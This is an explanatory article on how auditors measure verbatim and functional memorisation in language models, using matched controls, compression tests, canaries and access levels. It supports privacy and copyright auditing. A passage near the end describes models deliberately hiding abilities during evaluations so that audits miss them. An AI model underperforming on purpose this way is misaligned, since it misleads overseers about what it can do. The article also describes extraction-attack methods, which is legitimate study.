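Experiments with planted content show how often auditors miss content that a model has memorised. Auditors can also report text as memorised when the model only guessed it or copied it from the prompt. To measure how often this happens, researchers can run the same extraction procedure on similar text that cannot have been in the model's training data. Many studies omit this matched comparison or treat it as an informal check.

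### Matches that need no memorisation

Any good language model can continue the alphabet, a list of dates or a repeating phrase. Cooper and colleagues informally tested Llama 3.1 70B on a nonsense sequence of a few unrelated words repeated in the same order, and the model continued it with high probability.

A model can also reproduce text because the prompt contains it. Cooper and colleagues asked the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from after its training ended. It repeated 70.1 per cent of the training passages exactly and 70.6 per cent of the unseen ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who tested only the training passages could have wrongly reported that 70 per cent of them were extractable.

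Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem in their 2020 study of GPT-2. They found no simple definition that excluded it, because someone could also ask a model to repeat a text in, say, lower case. They avoided it by using only short prompts.

Even when a short prompt makes a model reproduce a text, this does not show that the model memorised it if a program searched for a prompt that works. A strong enough search can make a model produce almost any text. In experiments with soft prompts, a single trained vector made a model produce more than 1,500 tokens of text it had never seen. A prompt made of ordinary tokens holds less information, but it can still push a model towards a particular sentence.

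### The compression test

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that allows such searches but limits the length of the prompt. A program looks for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given text, and the researcher calculates

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the prompt

Under one test, a text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to the length of the prompt that produced it, both in tokens, is above 1. The idea is that a prompt shorter than the text cannot spell it out, so the model must supply the rest. In one example, a 4-token prompt produced a 12-token line from *Hamlet*, a ratio of 3.

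Cooper and colleagues tried this test on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a comment the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The model dates from 2023, so it cannot have memorised Brunson's remark, but both remarks passed. The search found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17 tokens (a ratio of 1.21) and a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23 (1.05).

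Brunson's remark passed the test by a single token, and its prompt, unlike Gretzky's, reused some of the remark's words. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the test could penalise such overlap, which might make Brunson's remark fail. The *Hamlet* prompt also contained the first words of its target.

Cooper and colleagues also had to change the rule for success, because in 11 of their 16 runs the published code reported a success even though the model did not reproduce the text when they ran it normally. They instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which guarantees only about a 9 per cent chance of getting the whole 23-token remark in one attempt.

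Comparing token counts makes the test easier to pass than it seems, because a prompt can have fewer tokens than the text and still carry enough information to specify it. The search can choose each token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, so a token can carry up to about 15 bits of information, and 22 tokens up to about 330. An English sentence needs far fewer bits, because a language model can predict much of it. If each of the remark's 23 tokens took 4 bits on average, the whole remark would take only 92.

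Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for false positives. Their procedure compressed none of 100 random strings and none of the sentences they took from news articles published after training. But they ran these checks only on Pythia models, while their main results come from Llama 2 7B Chat and Phi-1.5. Random strings and news sentences also don't resemble famous quotations. The Brunson result is a single case, so it does not establish a false positive rate either. Passing this test does not show that Llama 2 has memorised Gretzky's line, though it probably has, given how often people quote it.

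### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues turned the matched comparison into a statistical test, which they call a conformal test. The researcher chooses its false positive rate in advance, meaning how often it may claim memorisation for text that was not in the training data. The test has five steps:

1. **Choose candidates.** These are passages that the researcher knows or suspects were in the training data.
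2. **Choose controls.** The researcher picks N passages by the same rule, with the same source, format and length, but from text that was not in the training data. Usually this means text published later.
3. **Score all of them.** The researcher uses the same model, decoding rule and way of choosing prompts for candidates and controls. The score is usually the generation probability.
4. **Calculate a p-value for each candidate.** The formula is

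   p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

5. **Decide.** If the p-value is no higher than the chosen false positive rate, the researcher claims that the model memorised the passage. Otherwise, they make no claim.

Suppose a researcher has 19 controls and accepts a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The three highest control scores are 3, 0.8 and 0.2 per cent. The table shows the results for three invented candidates.

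| Candidate | Generation probability | Controls at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Memorised |
| B | 1% | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Memorised |
| C | 0.5% | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No claim |

To apply this rule as a threshold, the researcher multiplies the chosen false positive rate by N + 1 and rounds down to a whole number, K. A candidate passes if it scores strictly higher than the K-th highest control. Here K is 2, so a candidate needs a generation probability above 0.8 per cent.

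The test keeps to its false positive rate because an unseen candidate, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to take any rank from first to twentieth among the 20 scores. The test gives a false positive only if that candidate ranks first or second, which happens 10 per cent of the time. This holds however the scores are distributed, as long as an unseen candidate and the controls are exchangeable, which means that swapping any of them would not change the probability of any set of scores.

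The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. A false positive rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 controls, and 0.1 per cent requires at least 999.

The test needs no special rule for prompts that contain the answer, because the controls then score as high as the candidates. This raises the threshold, so candidates rarely pass it. The same method could fix the compression test. A researcher could run the prompt search on 99 recent quotations and count an older one as memorised only if its compression ratio was higher than all of theirs.

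The test is a form of membership inference, which means judging whether a text was in the training data. The strongest earlier methods compare the model with many others, some trained with the text and some without it. Cooper and colleagues instead compare different texts on one model, so an auditor does not have to train any others.

The test's accuracy depends on the controls. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test wrongly flags too many texts as memorised. If some of them were in the training data, perhaps because a new article quotes an old one, the threshold may be too high and the test may miss memorised text. Some works have no close match. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an auditor would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and report that the match is looser.

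The false positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn, so the true rate for any one set may be higher or lower. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1 per cent, the true rate lies between about 0.03 and 0.2 per cent for 95 per cent of such sets. The target applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1 per cent should expect about five false claims. To keep the chance of any false claim among them to 0.1 per cent, the simplest correction divides the target by the number of passages, which would require about five million controls.

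### Ten tokens or fifty

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They used 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and tested it on the next 10 or 50.

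| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed for a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false positive floor is the rate at which the test flags unseen passages. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 377 of the 5,000 training passages. The floor implies that about 92 of 5,000 similar passages would match without memorisation, which is equal to 24 per cent of the apparent extractions. The comparison does not show which of the 377 passages the model has memorised.

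At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 37 training passages and one control. That control contained text from before the training cutoff, so the 0.04 per cent baseline for chance matches is too high.

The last two rows use generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding. Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so easy to guess that a candidate needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from them. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of about 1 in 112,000 is enough. Longer suffixes therefore give evidence of memorisation for more passages, although the model reproduces far fewer of them.

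When Cooper and colleagues inspected the controls, they found 12 that contained older text. Removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token suffixes from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent at the strictest level the test allows, a false positive rate of about 0.02 per cent. A few contaminated controls can therefore cause a strict test to miss most of the memorisation it would otherwise find.

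The test can also separate memorisation from larger models' better guessing, because the researchers set a threshold for each model. With the cleaned controls, ordinary sampling and a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, the memorisation estimates were 2.74 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 3.68 per cent for the 13-billion version and 3.70 per cent for the 32-billion version. The estimates for the two larger models differed clearly only when the researchers allowed more false positives.

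A model that has not memorised the candidates' wording may still predict them more easily than the controls, because training data that ends in 2023 covers the people and events of 2021 to 2023 but not those of 2024. The true floor for 10-token suffixes, which may consist of little more than a name and a date, would then be higher than 1.84 per cent. The problem should matter less for 50-token suffixes, which are much harder to guess exactly.

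### Text the model never saw word for word

Some researchers object that a model can reproduce a passage that was not in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model could still complete after researchers filtered overlapping text out of its training data. These include the alphabet, a run of dates in December, a repeated phrase, a dictionary website's standard text about a mushroom, and a list of early American presidents with their years in office.

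These examples probably have different explanations. Any good model can continue the alphabet or a calendar. The dictionary text follows a template that the model could have learned from the site's other entries. The list of presidents exists in many slightly different versions, so a model could have memorised it from one that the filter missed.

Cooper and colleagues make this last point in their reply, arguing that text is not truly unseen if the training data contains a near-duplicate, and that the study did not remove near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment. It looked for training passages that OLMo 2 1B could complete and found many software licences and other standard text. It then removed every exact copy of 1,000 such passages from the data for a new training run. But the same licence often appears with a different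 year or owner, and removing exact copies leaves these near-duplicates in place.

Cooper and colleagues make the same criticism of *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes what a model stores about its particular training data from what it learns about language in general. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. With more training data, the models memorised more until they reached this capacity, then began to generalise and memorised less.

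However, a limit on total storage barely restricts how much of any one text a model can store. If the same figure held for a model with 70 billion weights, the model could store about 250 billion bits. The first Harry Potter novel has roughly 100,000 tokens, and at 3 bits per token it would take up about a millionth of that space. A model can therefore store a popular book almost completely even if it stores almost nothing about most of its training data.

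Completing a passage does not prove that this exact passage was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues agree, which is why they count near-duplicates as training text. Extraction still has some value as evidence, because a matched comparison already allows for predictable text such as the alphabet.

Researchers can always explain a model's completion of an unseen passage by suggesting that a near-duplicate exists somewhere in trillions of tokens of training data. This explanation is much more convincing when they find the earlier text, as Cooper and colleagues did for their 12 Wikipedia controls.

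### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A dispute about copyrighted books shows how much these choices can affect a result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books after fine-tuning. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper, who also led the work on matched comparisons, published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

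Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) to write a full passage of prose from a summary of its plot, then tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words, and sampled 100 outputs per summary. They then calculated

coverage = words of the book inside a matching run of at least five words, divided by all words in the book

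A run of words counts if it appears in any of the outputs and anywhere in the book. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five or more words that also appeared in the summary in the prompt, to avoid counting text copied from it.

Cooper objects that five words are too few. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The Wikipedia experiment supports this objection, because even 10-token matches included many false positives. The outputs together are also about 100 times as long as each book, which gives common phrases many chances to match. If a phrase appears in one output and six times in the book, all six places count as covered. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the paper reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent, although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt.

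Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries may reveal the text. They keep the events in their original order and often include names and phrases from the book. In an invented example, a summary says that an old sailor named Tom takes his dog and walks slowly down to the harbour. The model writes "Tom and his dog walked down to the harbour", which happens to be the book's wording. These nine words count as memorised because the longest run they share with the summary is four words, but a model could have written them from the summary without seeing the book.

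Liu and colleagues could have measured both problems by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Instead, they fine-tuned the models on artificial stories and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. According to Cooper, the paper described the result as near-zero extraction, although GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3 per cent before any fine-tuning to 19.4 per cent afterwards. The longest match in a single output was 18 words both times. Cooper points out that 19.4 per cent would count as nearly a fifth of the book in the main experiments.

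Cooper also criticises the paper for not reporting its costs, and estimates that GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. The extracted fragments can't be put in order without a copy of the book.

But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to more than 460 words, as genuine extraction, because neither chance nor a summary could explain them. Cooper also accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised in earlier training, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of such text that nobody has yet found.

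Liu and colleagues do not mention Cooper's criticism in the current version of their paper, but they include checks relevant to it, such as a breakdown of the matches by length, which Cooper had said was missing. The table shows the five results with the largest share of coverage from long matches, followed by the averages. The long-match averages are approximate, calculated from the published shares.

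| Book and model | Coverage, matches of 5 words or more | Coverage, matches of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens*, GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |
| Average, fine-tuned on a different author | 48.5% | about 2.7% |
| Average, fine-tuned on the same author | 35.2% | about 0.6% |

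Most of the coverage that Liu and colleagues report comes from short matches, though they argue that it does not come from short generic ones. Runs of five to nine words account for 76.6 per cent of the covered words for models fine-tuned on a different author, and 89.8 per cent for models fine-tuned on the same author.

They also estimated how much coverage arises by chance, by comparing books with outputs the models had written for unrelated books. These outputs covered 11.1 per cent of a book on average, nearly a third of the 35.2 per cent average for models fine-tuned on the same author. This control accounts for common phrases but not for leaks from the summaries, because the summaries used to produce these outputs described other books.

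A further check of the summaries found that, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match the model produced. This is good evidence that leaks from the summaries do not explain the long matches, which Cooper had already accepted as genuine. It gives little evidence about the runs of five to nine words, where Cooper thinks leaks are plausible.

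The long matches show that GPT-4o has memorised most of *Coraline* and large parts of several other popular books. The evidence is much weaker for a typical book in the study. The models may have memorised many of the shorter runs too, but estimating how many would require results for books they cannot have seen.

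## What follows when nothing comes out?

If an auditor gives a model the first half of a passage and the second half never appears in 100,000 sampled continuations, the model may not have memorised the passage. Or it may have memorised it but give the second half too low a probability to appear in that many samples, reproduce it only after a different prompt, or have stored the content in different words. A matched comparison can't rule out these possibilities, because it limits how often an auditor wrongly claims memorisation, not how often they miss it.

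The auditor can still put an upper limit on the passage's generation probability, p. Setting the chance that n tries all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 failures, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 0.003 per cent for that prompt and decoding rule. This result is weaker than it seems, because a 50-token passage's probability falls below that limit even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.81.

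### A control for each book

Cooper and colleagues measured how much memorised text is too improbable to sample. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and paired each with a book the same author published after the training data ended in December 2023. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was *The Secret of Secrets*, a 2025 novel from the same series. Passages from the newer book show how probable Brown's prose can be just because it is predictable.

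The researchers ran the sliding prefix-suffix test on both books, using 50 tokens for each prefix and each suffix. They took the highest suffix probability in the control book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used it as the threshold for the older book. Before setting the threshold, they removed control passages that quoted earlier works, because a single famous quotation could raise it close to 1. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

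| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One passage | – |

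A 50-token passage has a probability of only 10⁻²¹ even when its tokens have an average probability of about 0.38. Passages covering more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded 10⁻²¹, but no passage of Brown's own prose in the new novel did.

Nobody could find a passage this improbable by sampling. By the formula above, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3 divided by 10⁻²¹, or 3 × 10²¹, tries. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

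In 100,000 tries per passage, the model would produce only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7 per cent allowing up to five edits per passage. An auditor who sampled that often and counted only exact copies would miss over four fifths of the text that shows evidence of memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a definition with two conditions. A passage is extractably memorised if

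1. **the model has memorised it**, meaning that its score exceeds the threshold from a matched comparison, and
2. **someone could realistically reproduce it**, meaning that a fixed procedure generates it within n tries with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The researcher chooses n and δ, which here are 100,000 and 5 per cent. A failed extraction is evidence only about the second condition.

The second condition also depends on the decoding method. The researchers used beam search, which took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage, and recovered exact text covering 10.4 per cent of the novel, including 1.8 per cent of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably not have produced. But the search returned 800 candidates per passage, and someone without the book would not know which was right. The top candidates alone covered 6.1 per cent.

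The 68.5 per cent figure is less certain than the results on Wikipedia passages, because the threshold comes from a single control book and has no known false positive rate. The training data probably included reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, which could make its text easier to predict even where the model has not memorised the wording. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 still leaves 55.6 per cent of the book above it. That is some reassurance, but over 50 tokens the increase only raises the required average probability per token from 0.38 to 0.48.

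The test of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* is the best example of an informative negative result. The book was in the training data, but its scores look just like those of its control. The test covered the whole book and could detect probabilities far too low to sample, so its result is much more informative than a failed attempt at sampling. However, it used only 50-token prefixes, and longer ones extracted far more of some other books.

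### One test or many

An auditor may also find nothing because they tried only one prompt on one version of a model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured how much a single test misses. It tested 100,000 passages from the training data of the Pythia models, varying the prompt, the size of the model and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a given stage of training). It counted a passage as extracted if any combination reproduced it.

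Small changes to the prompt increased the number of extracted passages by over 20 per cent, and using several checkpoints increased it up to 1.5 times. Varying two of the three factors together extracted two to three times as much as the basic test. Varying all three extracted still more, though the gains became smaller. The pattern was the same for models trained on deduplicated data, which reproduced less text overall.

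Combining tests extracts more because a stronger test misses some of what a weaker one finds. Longer prompts and larger models extract more on average, but some passages came out only after a shorter prompt or from a smaller model. Leaving out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, hardly changed the combined total. For a given amount of computation, a well-chosen mix of less compute-intensive tests also extracted more than the single most compute-intensive test.

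Comparing texts less strictly had a similar effect. With 500-token suffixes, accepting a 95 per cent match instead of an exact one doubled the extraction rate.

More and colleagues also tested 2,000 personal details from the training data, giving each model the text that preceded each detail. In the best single test, the model produced 22.2 per cent of them within the next 100 tokens. Combining model sizes raised this to 31.0 per cent, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33.1 per cent. This increase is harder to interpret than the one for 50-token passages, because every extra model adds another chance to guess a short detail. The researchers did not report the same test on details that the models had never seen.

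Developers can run such combined tests more easily than outsiders, since few companies publish their checkpoints. Companies do release models in several sizes and update them regularly, so outsiders can run some similar tests. But those versions may differ in their training data, whereas all the Pythia models in the experiment were trained on the same data in the same order.

### Presence without reproduction

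Membership inference can give a positive result where extraction gives none, because it tests only whether a text was in the training data. A positive result does not show that anyone could extract the text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (December 2025) cites research on models with up to a billion weights in which the texts most exposed to membership inference were not necessarily the ones most at risk of extraction.

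A negative result from membership inference is also weak evidence. The same paper describes a benchmark on which existing methods did little better than guessing when the seen and unseen texts were closely matched. On other benchmarks, the methods did well largely because the two sets of texts came from different periods. A simple classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly using only which words each text contained, without using the model.

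The paper's own experiments test whether membership inference helps to extract a particular passage. The researchers had GPT-Neo 1.3B generate 20 suffixes for each of 1,000 prefixes from its training data, and used different scores to choose one suffix per prefix. Choosing the suffix with the highest probability was correct for 50.8 per cent of the prefixes, and the best of ten more elaborate scores was correct for 51.0 per cent.

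The scores were more useful for judging whether the chosen suffix was correct. A common measure is the chance that a correct suffix scores higher than a wrong one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Plain probability achieved 82.6 per cent, and a score that compares a suffix's probability with and without its prefix achieved 87.9 per cent.

The improvement was modest. At a threshold that accepted 5 per cent of the wrong suffixes, 40.9 per cent of the correct ones passed with the better score, compared with 37.2 per cent with plain probability. Someone using the better score would still reject nearly six out of ten successful extractions.

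The advantage was also unreliable for personal data. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on emails containing phone numbers and had them complete the numbers. The more elaborate score separated right from wrong numbers slightly better than plain probability for one model (92.7 against 91.3 per cent) and worse for the other (87.1 against 90.6 per cent).

### Canaries

Canaries, like planted behaviours, give an auditor known content to look for. The developer creates a set of artificial records, adds some to the training data and keeps the rest as controls. The auditor then uses the trained model to try to tell the two groups apart, and can count misses and false alarms.

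An audit's result depends heavily on the choice of canaries. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, point out that developers have often used random tokens, which are not necessarily what a model memorises most easily. Attackers extract whatever comes out most easily, so developers can report little memorisation in models from which other researchers extract training data.

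Panda and colleagues designed canaries that were easier to detect. Each was ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. In some, the secret was a token that was rare in the training data, or one that seldom followed the token before it. In others, it was a new token that appeared nowhere else. The researchers fine-tuned several models on conversations in which each canary appeared about once.

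On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, the audit detected 49.6 per cent of the inserted records when it used the new canaries, compared with 4.2 per cent when it used random ones, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An auditor who used only random canaries could have concluded that the model retained almost nothing about individual records. But the higher figure describes records chosen to be easy to detect, so it does not mean that half of the real conversations were equally exposed.

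Canaries can also test differential privacy. The guarantee's ε sets an upper limit on leakage, and an audit gives a lower limit. Panda and colleagues created 1,000 canaries, inserted a random half into the training data and made 100 guesses about which ones were included. The more guesses are right, the higher ε must be.

For models trained with a theoretical ε of 4, the audit gave a lower limit of about 1. The corresponding values of e^ε are about 55 and 2.7. The true leakage lies between the two limits. A lower limit above 4 would have revealed a mistake in the privacy training.

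This audit could not have reached the theoretical ε of 4, so its lower limit of 1 does not show that the model is safer than promised. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have given a lower limit of only 2.99 at 99 per cent confidence. Weak canaries widen the gap further. In four experiments with a small GPT-2 model, each with a theoretical ε of 4, the lower limit averaged 0.97 when the secrets were new tokens and 0.09 when they were random tokens.

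The audit also worked only under favourable conditions. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the model on each inserted canary about 100 times. The lower limit fell to zero when they used each canary about once, and also when they trained the model to predict the whole text, as developers do in pre-training, instead of only the secret. In both cases the theoretical limit was still 4, so the model could still have leaked information that the audit did not detect.

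Canaries made of odd tokens do not resemble anything a customer would write. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B write artificial records instead, sampling with extra randomness so that the text was unusual but mostly readable. They fine-tuned the same model on Enron emails mixed with 3,000 of these records and held out another 3,000 as controls.

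They then tested membership inference by measuring how much fine-tuning had raised each record's probability. To test reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a record and checked whether it produced the next 10, then subtracted the number of controls that the model also completed. The level of randomness that worked best was lower for reconstruction than for membership inference. A canary that is ideal for detecting whether a record was in the fine-tuning data can therefore understate how much text an attacker could recover.

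### The same content in another form

Even a thorough search for copied text can miss leaked information that has changed form. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on private records and release only artificial text that the model has written. A private record may slightly change the choice of words across the text without any sentence resembling the original. To detect this, Mitchell and colleagues train a second model on the artificial text and test that model for the original canaries. They report that this method is much more sensitive than earlier ones and can even recover parts of some canaries.

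Program code can also leak without matching word for word, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, studied functions, which are short sections of a program that each carry out one task. They gave a model a function's name and inputs, along with some of the code before it, and let the model write the rest. They counted the function as functionally memorised if three conditions held:

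1. The model's version behaved like the original, giving the same results for at least 80 per cent of the test inputs.
2. Its text differed enough from the original that an ordinary check for near-copies would miss it.
3. A reference model that had not trained on this set of code did not write a version that behaved the same way.

A coding agent (a model that can write and run programs) compared the behaviour of the original and new versions by running them on about ten inputs. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model wrote a completely restructured version that gave the same results as the original for 80 per cent of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none of them.

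The researchers tested four open models on code in up to five programming languages, choosing functions whose logic an owner might want to protect. The models had functionally memorised between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of the functions, and they reproduced 0.3 to 1.0 per cent almost word for word when the reference model did not. For OLMo 3 32B, the largest model tested, a text comparison missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the behaviour test flagged.

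The behaviour test found no match for 66.9 per cent of the functions that the text comparison flagged, often because they shared only standard code or comments with the original. An auditor of a code model therefore needs both tests.

Some of the functional matches may reflect better programming skill rather than memorisation. The reference models were mostly earlier versions of the same models, so the later versions had also trained on a lot of code that wasn't in the test. Meeus and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing functions with specific logic and leaving out descriptions of what each function should do. A skilled model can guess how to sort a list, but it is much less likely to guess a company's fixed values for particular cities.

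Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, which is too slow for a large collection. The best of the faster methods was a judge model that read both versions. It found 68 per cent of the functions that behaved alike, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, while text comparisons found 26 to 29 per cent at the same false positive rate. But only about 2 per cent of the functions in this test behaved alike, so roughly four in ten of the judge's flags would be false alarms. An auditor could use the judge to select functions and then run only those.

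Removing copied text from the training data may not prevent this kind of memorisation. When the model reproduced a Python function's behaviour but not its text, the training data contained an average of 83 other functions with similar meaning but different wording. When it reproduced neither, the average was about 14. Meeus and colleagues suggest that developers also remove these similar functions, but they did not train a model to test whether this works.

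## What can developers, regulators and courts conclude from such an audit?

A copyright holder may need only one convincing extraction to show that a model contains their work. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe has a harder task, because they have to use what an auditor managed to extract to argue about what anyone else could. Regulators and judges hear both kinds of claim. In Europe and the United States, much of the legal debate is now about how easily the material can be extracted, which auditors can measure.

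### From a test result to a risk

A reassuring audit claims to set an upper limit: nobody will get more out of the model in real use than the auditor did. Auditors can rarely test the harm itself. If they worry that a model might plant security flaws in a company's software, they give it similar but artificial programming tasks, bring out the best performance they can and estimate the real risk from that. The estimate holds only if three premises are true:

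1. The auditor tries at least as hard as any likely attacker.
2. The test resembles the real case.
3. The model does not respond differently because it is a test.

Whether the auditor tried hard enough depends on how the audit's people, skills and computing power compare with an attacker's. A team of 100 full-time testers probably outdoes any lone criminal, but not everyone who might download an open model. The AI Security Institute points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A few hundred plain questions may represent what a curious customer would try, but not what a specialist who can train a soft prompt could do.

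Attackers' methods also improve, and Lemley and Cooper think later methods will probably extract more training data than today's can. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the audit when a better method appears, and change or withdraw the model if necessary. A developer cannot recall published weights, so an audit of an open model has to allow for methods that do not exist yet.

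An audit can miss a hidden ability even when the auditor works hard. Suppose an auditor has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five of them to bring out hidden abilities, and tests it on the other five. If the model hides only one ability, and only a task in the test half uses it, the training may not bring it out. A larger random sample would probably put examples of every ability in both halves, but dangerous tasks are expensive to write. Auditors also sometimes make the two halves different on purpose, so that the training doesn't simply teach the skill they want to test for, but this makes a hidden ability more likely to stay hidden.

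A model may do worse on a test than it could because it deliberately hides an ability, because its safety training makes it avoid the task, or because it imitates how a person would answer when another approach would work better. Further training should remove these habits if it rewards better performance. But people may be unable to write good enough examples, as happened when researchers gave locked models answers from a weaker model. Human examples can also teach a model the wrong approach. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that copied the experts might do worse.

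Reinforcement learning does not need human examples, but it cannot reward a model's best strategy if the model never tries it. Testers can suggest strategies and check that the model follows them, but this helps only with strategies they can think of.

Calculating the probability of generating a memorised passage largely avoids this problem, because the auditor supplies the passage and the model doesn't have to choose a strategy. The result still depends on the prompt and on any training that taught the model not to repeat the text.

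If any of the three premises fails, the audit gives only a lower limit on how much private data or toxic text the model can produce. That may be enough to stop a release but not to justify one.

The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist for researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of the training data and fixing obvious failures before drawing conclusions. Its researchers also share negative results with each other. These practices reduce the auditor's mistakes, but they cannot rule out that an attacker would try harder.

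### What more access allows an auditor to conclude

Each level of access changes what a failure to find anything means.

| Access | What it adds | What the auditor can conclude from finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and replies | These prompts did not work in this number of attempts |
| Output probabilities | The exact generation probability of a known passage | The passage is improbable after these prompts, even if sampling could never have measured it |
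| Weights | Soft prompts, adapters, gradients and further training | Much stronger searches also failed |
| Training data | Real passages to test, and a way to check that controls are unseen | The result covers text that the model did learn from |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why text-only access is not enough. An auditor with only this access cannot test the model separately from its filters, so a clean result may depend entirely on a filter that the developer could later remove. The choice of prompts also biases the result. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

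They also argue that auditors should have the weights even when customers will only exchange text with the product. Withstanding attacks that use the weights is stronger evidence of safety than withstanding attacks through a chat window. But an auditor who trains an adapter may draw out text that no customer of a closed service could, so a successful attack needs a separate argument about who could repeat it.

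Companies have resisted giving such access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To address the risk of leaks, they suggest that auditors either run any procedure they like on the weights without being able to copy them, or work in a secure facility under legal obligations.

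### When does a model contain personal data?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to argue that a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The main guidance on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators. The Irish regulator had asked for the opinion.

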